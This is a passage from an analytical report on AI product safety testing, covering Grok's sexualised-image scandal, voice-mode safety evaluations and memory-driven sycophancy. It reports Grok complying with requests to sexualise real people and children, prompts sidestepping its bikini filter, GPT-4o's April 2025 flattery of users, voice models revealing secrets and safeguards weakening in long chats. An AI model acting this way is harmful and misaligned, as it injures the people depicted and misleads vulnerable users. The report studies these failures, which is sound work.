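The effect of the first restriction supports this reading. On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell steeply. It fell even though the standalone Grok app still made pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders cannot count pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an estimate that the app's daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part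 of December, though the scandal also drew a lot of attention to Grok.

There is less evidence on what people used Grok for than on how much they used it. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Most of the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. Fontana and colleagues later collected about two million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026, and found that Grok had generated an image in 2.5% of them. Bouchaud counted requests while Fontana and colleagues counted finished images, and by February only subscribers could get an image through the account. Still, the tenfold gap suggests that image-making went from a major use of the account to a minor one within two months. Neither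 study covers the weeks before the button was introduced, so the size of the initial jump in image-making's share of use is unknown.

### Two estimates of the sexualised share

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether the images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative. They applied that share to the 4.4 million images to get a total of at least 1.8 million.

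The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed a man, woman or child in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales to about three million overall.

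The 41% and 65% figures differ because the two groups counted different people. The Independent puts CCDH's estimate for images of women at almost two million, close to The New York Times's 1.8 million. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. That is some 160,000 for the day, of the same order as The New York Times's total, which works out at 200,000 a day.

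CCDH's most widely quoted figure concerns children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and since each sampled image stands for about 231 others, CCDH estimated a total of 23,338. The sampling error is easy to work out. The share is p = 101/20,000, or 0.505%, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) ≈ 0.05 percentage points.

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.41% to 0.60%. Multiplying by 4.6 million gives 19,000 to 28,000 images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and the true number could be several thousand lower or higher by chance alone.

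Labelling adds further errors. CCDH used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to label the images and checked the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). This check can remove images of adults that the model mistook for children, but it cannot recover images of children that the model missed. People also have to guess ages from AI-altered images. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000, compared with CCDH's 101. That difference is too large for chance in two random samples of that size. The studies covered different days and used different definitions.

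Labelling errors could shift the estimate of three million much more than sampling error, which is only about 30,000 images either way. The labelling software had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the software flagged. If the score held for the whole sample, the true total would be about 2.7 million if every error was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million if every error was a missed image.

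Neither study shows how many people objected to being depicted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures Grok generated from text alone. Some people had also asked for pictures of themselves. Gold cites research by Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, suggesting that the trend may have begun with adult-content creators using Grok to advertise. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who had given no sign of consenting.

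The shares are also not failure rates, because xAI's acceptable use policy at the time did not clearly prohibit editing an adult's photograph to show a swimsuit. It prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. As with ChatGPT's Ghibli portraits, a test based on the existing rules could have passed many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

### What the restrictions left open

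CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that Grok's replies had become stricter in the days before X changed the rule. On 14 January, X's safety team said in a statement quoted by DW that it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction also applied to paying users. X said it would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

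The new rules depended on how a user reached Grok. Gizmodo, which called the announcement confusing, noted that the technical block covered only requests made by tagging the Grok account, while the location-based block also covered the Grok tab inside X. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button that X had launched in December. Users could also still make sexual images in the standalone app and on the website. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters tested the chatbot and found that it would sexualise people even after they warned it that the subjects did not consent.

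Some pictures made before the restrictions stayed online. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some images could still be opened at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform.

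Fontana and colleagues provide the best measurement of how often Grok made sexualised images of real people at users' request on X itself. They could still retrieve the pictures from 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. A vision-language model, which reads both text and pictures, flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. We can't tell from a user's wording whether someone consented, but 96% of the confirmed cases were requests about a third person.

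Comparing that 3% with CCDH's 65% cannot show that the restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues looked for an explicit request about a real person, while CCDH counted anyone in a swimsuit. Fontana's team say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. They also studied only conversations that had produced an image, which leaves out requests that Grok refused outright, so the study doesn't show how often the new block succeeded. It does show how much a human check can matter, since the reviewer rejected 42% of what the software had flagged. CCDH's software had an easier task because it only had to judge what a picture showed.

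The requests that succeeded suggest where the block was weak. X had named bikinis as its example, and only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into a bikini or other swimwear. But 60.4% made clothing more revealing, 54.1% put the person into a sexualised outfit, and 20.2% changed the pose or camera angle (these categories overlap). In January, Conger and colleagues had already noticed that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would produce leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A filter built around the words used in the scandal would produce this pattern, but without a similar count from early January, nobody can show that users changed their requests to get around it.

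The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the total. Blocking those nine accounts would have prevented about 310 cases, provided their owners did not return under other names.

### What xAI and X knew beforehand

Finding this problem required very little testing. One person who worked with Grok's image generator told The Washington Post that requests to undress people were common from the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. At that rate, the chance that Grok would refuse three such requests in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The 90% is one anonymous worker's impression, not a measurement, but even if Grok had complied only 10% of the time, a tester who made 29 independent requests would have had a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once.

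The May reports had included the prompt "remove her clothes", so anyone at xAI could have tried it on the December version, with and without the new button. xAI did not answer The Washington Post's detailed questions, and the former employees quoted in the press do not describe a safety test of the button. It is still unclear whether the company ran one and ignored the result, or never ran one.

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the network's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of Siddiqui and colleagues' sources. Gold cites a November report in The Information that staff at X feared Grok's image generator could spread illegal or harmful pictures. On 24 December, the day the button appeared, users publicly warned each other not to post photographs of themselves, Creative Bloq reported.

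X's existing safeguards were also poorly suited to the new feature. The network typically found child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. A picture that Grok has just altered is new and will not match anything in the database, so the filter could have caught every known image and still missed all of these edits. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports that X has produced under European law assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

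Few people were responsible for acting on the warnings. xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. Safety staff at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. In early December, three senior employees in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. One of Gold's sources said that at a meeting in the weeks before the surge, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator.

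Much of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had left the companies, and some of their claims are more credible than others. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That is hard to reconcile with the company's small safety team and with Newcombe's report in May that the chatbot refused requests for full nudity. The narrower claims are more convincing because they come from several people in two separate investigations and match what anyone could see on X.

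The companies' public replies dealt mainly with illegal content and the users who requested it. xAI answered press enquiries with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and X said that it removed such material and suspended accounts. Musk later said that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok. CCDH's estimate does not directly contradict him, because its definition includes children in underwear or swimwear. Musk also suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might occasionally produce something unexpected, which xAI would fix at once. That explanation does not fit the plainly worded requests that reporters had published in May.

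The evidence therefore points to a bad decision more than to inadequate testing. Someone chose to release the button to all users at once, with no opt-out and no notice to the people in the pictures, after staff had raised the risk and the press had documented it. A test could have added useful detail, such as how often Grok altered photographs of children, and a forecast of demand might have made the likely number of victims harder to ignore. But managers would still have had to decide how to respond to a known risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that developers can build safeguards that check pictures for children, though these slow replies, use more computation and mistakenly refuse some requests. OpenAI had accepted such drawbacks in March when it refused to let ChatGPT edit realistic photographs of children.

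X eventually added a switch that users can set when they upload a picture to stop Grok from making altered versions of it, according to Briefly's *X quietly adds option to block Grok from editing uploaded media*. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff, including someone to develop models that detect abuse and threats to children.

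## Voice conversation

The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature passed each spoken turn through three models. One transcribed the speech, a language model replied to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. The language model received only text, so text safety test results carried over fairly well to voice conversations, apart from transcription errors.

In 2024 OpenAI introduced Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model, meaning that a single neural network takes in and produces sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives GPT-4o's average response time as 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person. The model also received information that a transcript leaves out, including the speaker's accent and tone, traffic outside and other people talking in the room.

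Timing also became an input. Advanced Voice Mode treated silence as the end of a turn, so it could start talking when the user had only paused to think, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). Its successor, GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It hands harder questions to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch), and OpenAI tested the two together.

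### Reading text tests aloud

Before the 2024 launch, OpenAI used Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, to convert its large existing collections of written test prompts to audio. It then played them to GPT-4o and graded a transcript of each reply. GPT-4o's replies were safe for 95% of typed prompts and 93% of spoken ones. OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over strongly from text to speech, although the share of unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%.

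Synthetic speech is unusually easy to understand because the voice is clear, nobody interrupts, and the words come from written text. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. It tested accents using 27 voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour. Anecdotal evidence suggested that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safeguards. The 93% is therefore close to a best-case result.

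Some of the risks in the system card had no equivalent in the text tests. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI limited the model to a few preset voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the output deviates from the chosen voice. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. GPT-4o might also identify a stranger from a recording, which would threaten privacy. After further training, it correctly refused 98% of requests to do this, up from 83%.

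OpenAI had no comparable figure for emotional reliance, the risk that people become attached to the product or substitute it for human company. Early testers had said things like "This is our last day together" to the model. OpenAI described these remarks as apparently benign and promised further study.

More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for further problems from March to June 2024. They used an internal tool for the first three phases. In the fourth, 65 of them held live conversations through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, which exposed the model to real microphones, rooms and interruptions. The red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and invent conspiracy theories, and worried that an emphatic voice would make these more persuasive. Because their work was exploratory, it could reveal problems but not how often users would encounter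 them.

### How many people talk to ChatGPT

OpenAI reported that by July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were speaking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at just under a billion, so about 15% of them spoke to it. The share who held voice conversations must be lower, because Dictation only turns speech into a written prompt. OpenAI mentions hands-free help, language practice, bedtime stories and chatting during a commute as typical uses, but doesn't report how common each one is.

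Nobody has published a time series that would show whether voice use jumped after either launch. OpenAI's monthly Signals data do not separate spoken messages from typed ones. Use may have risen gradually, or it may have jumped without anyone reporting it.

Voice use could still jump. GPT-Live became the default voice model for both free and paying users, and Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes the release as a step towards making speech the main way people use AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI brought its newest voice features to the ChatGPT desktop app, where people can ask the AI aloud to complete tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*).

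### Emotional conversations by voice and text

There is better evidence that people use voice differently from text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. These cues included a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. Most appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. They were slightly more common in the old three-model chain than in Advanced Voice Mode, so the more lifelike technology does not explain the difference.

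The researchers also analysed more than three million conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months. For most cues, the majority of these users rarely or never triggered the classifier, but the top tenth did so regularly, and a few of them did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide the people most at risk. The classifiers are rough and covered only English, but their results broadly agreed with what users said about themselves in a survey.

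These figures cannot show that voice makes people more emotional. Lonely people may choose to talk rather than type, which would make voice users lonelier than text users even if the feature had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age. If they instead assign the feature at random, the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the feature or from luck.

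*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the same two organisations ran on this principle. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice feature.

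The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end of the study, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. Negative numbers mean better outcomes for the voice groups. The figures appear to be points on each scale.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
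| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences were statistically significant but small. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest effect, on emotional dependence, is about a seventh of a standard deviation on that scale.

These results are harder to apply to a product because they are adjusted for time spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so the engaging voice raised use by about 42% compared with text. Longer use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less time with other people. The regression compares people who spent equal time, so it excludes one of the main ways voice might do harm, which is by increasing use. A developer deciding whether to launch the feature needs to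 know its total effect, including any extra use, and that could be less favourable than the results in the table.

The advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than comparable text users. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum. Lonely people may have talked for longer, so the trial cannot show that longer use made anyone lonelier.

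In the trial, which randomly assigned people to type or speak, the text conversations contained the most emotional content overall, the reverse of the pattern in the live product. This suggests that much of the threefold to tenfold gap came from who chose voice, and when, rather than from voice itself. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing may feel more private, especially in public. The assigned topics may also have made the trial's conversations unlike ordinary ones.

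In the trial, a classifier judged that the engaging voice ignored a user's discomfort or need for space in 14.2% of its messages, compared with 3.2% for text. The researchers think this may have happened partly because the voice cut people off.

The trial has several other weaknesses. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people signed up, so more than 60% did not finish the study. If different kinds of people dropped out of each group, the groups may no longer have been alike. Participants in the voice groups could still type. Both voices had specially written personalities, while the text group had ChatGPT's usual one, so the trial cannot separate the effect of sound from the effect of personality. Every group used a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could be seasonal. Four weeks may also be too short for a strong attachment to form.

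### The same requests in text and speech

Researchers have since repeated OpenAI's comparison of typed and spoken prompts on newer models. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models and found that the models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). But when it was supposed to withhold or black out secrets such as account numbers and access keys, it revealed them in 23.9% of the text tests and 77.7% of the tests in clear speech. The same rule applied to both formats, so the fact that some users would want an assistant to repeat their own account number does not explain the gap.

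Other results vary by model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found small differences in toxicity between audio and text, with Microsoft's Phi-4 worse in audio and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio worse in text. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) used recordings of volunteers reading harmful or stereotyped statements in five languages, and found that models were most vulnerable to speech overall. The rate of unsafe replies ranged from 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for the open model Voxtral, and averaged 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. When comparing formats, the researchers also counted borderline replies, which may be why they found that speech had a larger effect than Wang and colleagues did.

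A low unsafe rate can be partly accidental. In RedVox, 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's replies were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. An update that improved its understanding of speech could make some of those replies unsafe, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of harm, which matters if voice changes what people use a model for. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 gave unsafe replies to spoken requests about physical harm 9.2 percentage points less often than its average, and to those about psychological harm 8.4 points more often.

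Text tests converted to speech also leave out cases in which the words are harmless but the voice or background sound reveals a danger. Wang and colleagues had a child's voice ask, for example, how to drill holes in a wall. GPT-4o's audio model answered all such questions as if an adult had asked. The best speech model, Gemini 3 Flash, took account of the child in 49.3% of cases. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" in the prompt, the best text model did so in 92.5%. The speech models did badly even with instructions that the speaker and background might matter. *AOR-Bench* (2026) points out that background sound can also make an alarming sentence innocent. Models that ignore it may therefore refuse needlessly.

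Wang and colleagues repeated four of their tests with human recordings, and the average scores changed by only about three percentage points. Synthetic voices were therefore a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least for these tasks. The larger weakness of OpenAI's 2024 method was probably its choice of prompts, since even if a synthetic child's voice is convincing, it gets tested only if someone thinks to include it.

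Human recordings are also hard to collect and share. Only half of the 52 RedVox volunteers agreed to release their recordings, and 61.5% of those surveyed were uncomfortable releasing harmful statements in their own voice. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 speech models and found that only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages tested.

### Tests on real conversations and in the apps

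OpenAI can use recordings that no outsider has. For GPT-Live, it built one test from audio that users had agreed to share and another from synthetic speech. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports what share of replies were safe for Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) and for the main new model, GPT-Live-1.

| Category | AVM, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
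| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |

The two tests gave opposite results on emotional reliance. The fall from 88% to 82% was not statistically significant, so GPT-Live-1 may be no worse than its predecessor. But the synthetic test alone would have suggested a large improvement in a risk OpenAI had named two years earlier. OpenAI's explanation for the difference is that real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model, while the synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks.

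Both tests again use deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI built the real-user test around cases that the old models had handled badly, which favours the new models because the test covers the old models' weak points but not any that GPT-Live introduced. OpenAI also says it transcribed the recordings before generating replies, but does not make clear whether the model received the sound or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, even this test left out tone and background noise.

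Testing for emotional reliance took a long time to become routine. OpenAI created a test set for this alongside an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, fourteen months after the GPT-4o system card. With GPT-Live, OpenAI also promised to monitor emotional reliance after launch.

Outsiders can test the finished apps, but only on a small scale. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok the same account of a fight that had left the speaker injured, 30 times by text and 30 times by voice. They checked whether each reply told the user to get medical care. All 120 text replies did. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times out of 30, ChatGPT 21 times and Grok 10 times.

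Shorter replies explain part of the drop. Grok's typical answer shrank from 388 words in text to 42 in voice, which leaves less room for advice. But ChatGPT's answers were about equally long in both, and it still left out the advice nine times. The evidence is weaker for Claude and Gemini, because even if the format made no difference, all five omissions would fall in the same format by chance about one time in twenty.

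Lee and colleagues also sent the account directly to the companies' models, without the apps. All 120 replies recommended medical care, as in the text apps, but none asked whether the user was safe. In the voice apps, between 4 and 22 of every 30 replies asked this. The direct tests used different versions of the models, so the apps' instructions may not explain the whole difference. The study used only this one account, read by ten speakers, so it cannot show how often the voice apps fail to recommend medical care in other emergencies.

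## Memory and long conversations

A test of a voice product can treat each conversation as separate, but memory links conversations, so a remark a user made in March can change the answer to a question in June. OpenAI began trying out memory with a small share of ChatGPT's users in February 2024 and offered it to free and paying users by September, according to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

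### How product memory works

The underlying model stays the same when a product remembers something. The product stores text about the user outside the model and adds some of it to later requests. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide the process into three steps:

1. Extraction: software, usually another language model, reads a conversation and writes short notes about it.
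2. Retrieval: when the user returns, the system looks up the notes that seem relevant, or simply takes all of them.
3. Insertion: the system places the notes in the model's input alongside the new question.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat, although the parent doesn't mention jellyfish in the new request.

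Since April 2025, ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory, saved memories and chat history. Saved memories are notes that ChatGPT keeps, either at the user's request or on its own. Users can read and delete them, but deleting a chat does not delete the notes that came from it. Chat history is information that ChatGPT gathers from past conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, point out that outsiders don't know how commercial chatbots extract this information, and can't test the feature through the programming interfaces that most researchers use.

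In a test made of single fresh prompts, the memory store is empty and the model receives only the typed question, so even 300,000 prompts would never test memory. In the formula for adding a new use, requests that arrive with stored notes count as new, even if users type the same words as before. If six in ten requests carry notes and nobody has tested any of them, the ceiling on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 60%. The true rate would surely be far lower, but testing with fresh prompts can't establish that. Testing with one invented user profile wouldn't be enough either, because every user's notes are different.

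Much of the research on memory concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. *PersistBench* (2026) formally defines memory-induced sycophancy as a shift in an answer towards the user's view, caused by a stored belief or attribute such as the user's politics, when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer regardless of who asks it.

### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

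On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats, at first only for Plus and Pro subscribers. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote the following month that the change made a huge difference to how ChatGPT worked.

On 24 April, two weeks after the memory launch, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated version, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in response. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

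OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to OpenAI focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The second, dated 2 May, describes what the company's checks found before the launch.

The offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users, and later called this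 the wrong decision.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training will produce more of it and the trial will look like a success.

The model update was very probably the main cause. The flattery appeared with the update, and OpenAI responded by restoring the old model while keeping the new chat-history feature. OpenAI initially believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

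Memory's contribution is harder to judge. Free users did not get even a lighter form of chat history until 3 June, so it can't explain any flattery they saw in April. But the update included changes meant to make better use of memory, and the rollback removed those along with everything else. OpenAI said memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. It did not publish a comparison of the same model with memory on and off, which would have been the obvious way to measure its effect.

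The way people used ChatGPT made the consequences of its flattery more serious, though it did not cause the flattery. Excessive praise that does little harm in a reply about a poem can be dangerous in a reply to somebody in distress. OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for advice on very personal matters more than they had a year earlier. It gave no figures, and growth over a year is gradual rather than sudden. OpenAI's public usage data do not show which messages drew on stored notes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the memory launch changed what people asked.

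### Safeguards in long conversations

Within a single chat, the earlier messages act as memory because the model receives them again with each new message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

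Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people such failures might affect. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Earlier that month, Altman had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million (cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which would make these groups roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together, and they count people who may need a careful reply, whether or not they received one. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the estimates a great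 deal.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of conversation length using the chat histories of 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. They gave models part of a conversation and graded the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations had that many earlier messages to add, so part of the rise may reflect the kind of conversation rather than its length.

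The effect also varied by behaviour. After allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the conversation, Moore and colleagues found that each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about four percentage points. Romantic and similar relationship behaviour rose by about six points. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on active help with harm. They deliberately chose conversations that had gone wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The automatic grader also made mistakes, matching human labels 77.9% of the time.

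Other studies also suggest that tests of single messages miss some risks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that in conversations between nine chatbots and simulated vulnerable users, risk typically built up over several turns instead of appearing in one catastrophic reply.

Longer conversations don't always make a model less safe. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models told to play a character were at first more willing than usual to follow harmful requests. They refused more of these requests as the conversation went on, although in some conversations they also refused more harmless ones. The content of a conversation probably matters more than its length. A chatbot that has repeatedly endorsed a delusion is more likely to do so again, whereas many turns of ordinary dialogue may do no damage.

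Where researchers run a long test can matter as much as its length. Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some on the ChatGPT website and some through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Another model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as on the website and referred the user to outside help one-fortieth as often. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 and went the other way. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. This also switched memory off, so the study can't show what memory would have added.

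### The same questions with and without a user's history

Researchers can isolate the effect of stored context by asking a model the same question twice, once alone and once with information about the user. Jain and colleagues did this with real histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for their usual queries, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. These were adapted from Reddit posts, and other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor suggested that the person had done something wrong.

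The table shows how often this happened without context and the change in percentage points when the model received either the student's full chat history or a short profile extracted from it.

| Model | No context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
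| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the complete conversations behind it. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for some of the increase. Some of the effect of chat history had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues substituted unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also asked two of the models to explain political issues, and found that a user's history brought the explanations closer to the user's views only when the model could infer those views correctly.

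Later models seem less sensitive on average, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to lead a model to agree with a particular invented person. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as accepting a false claim. Placing the person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

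Another person's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, which is further evidence that length alone is not the problem. When this conversation came between the profile and the question, the total increase fell to 2.4 points. The effect may therefore be strongest in products that place their notes right next to the question. The people and their profiles were synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate how often this happens in real products.

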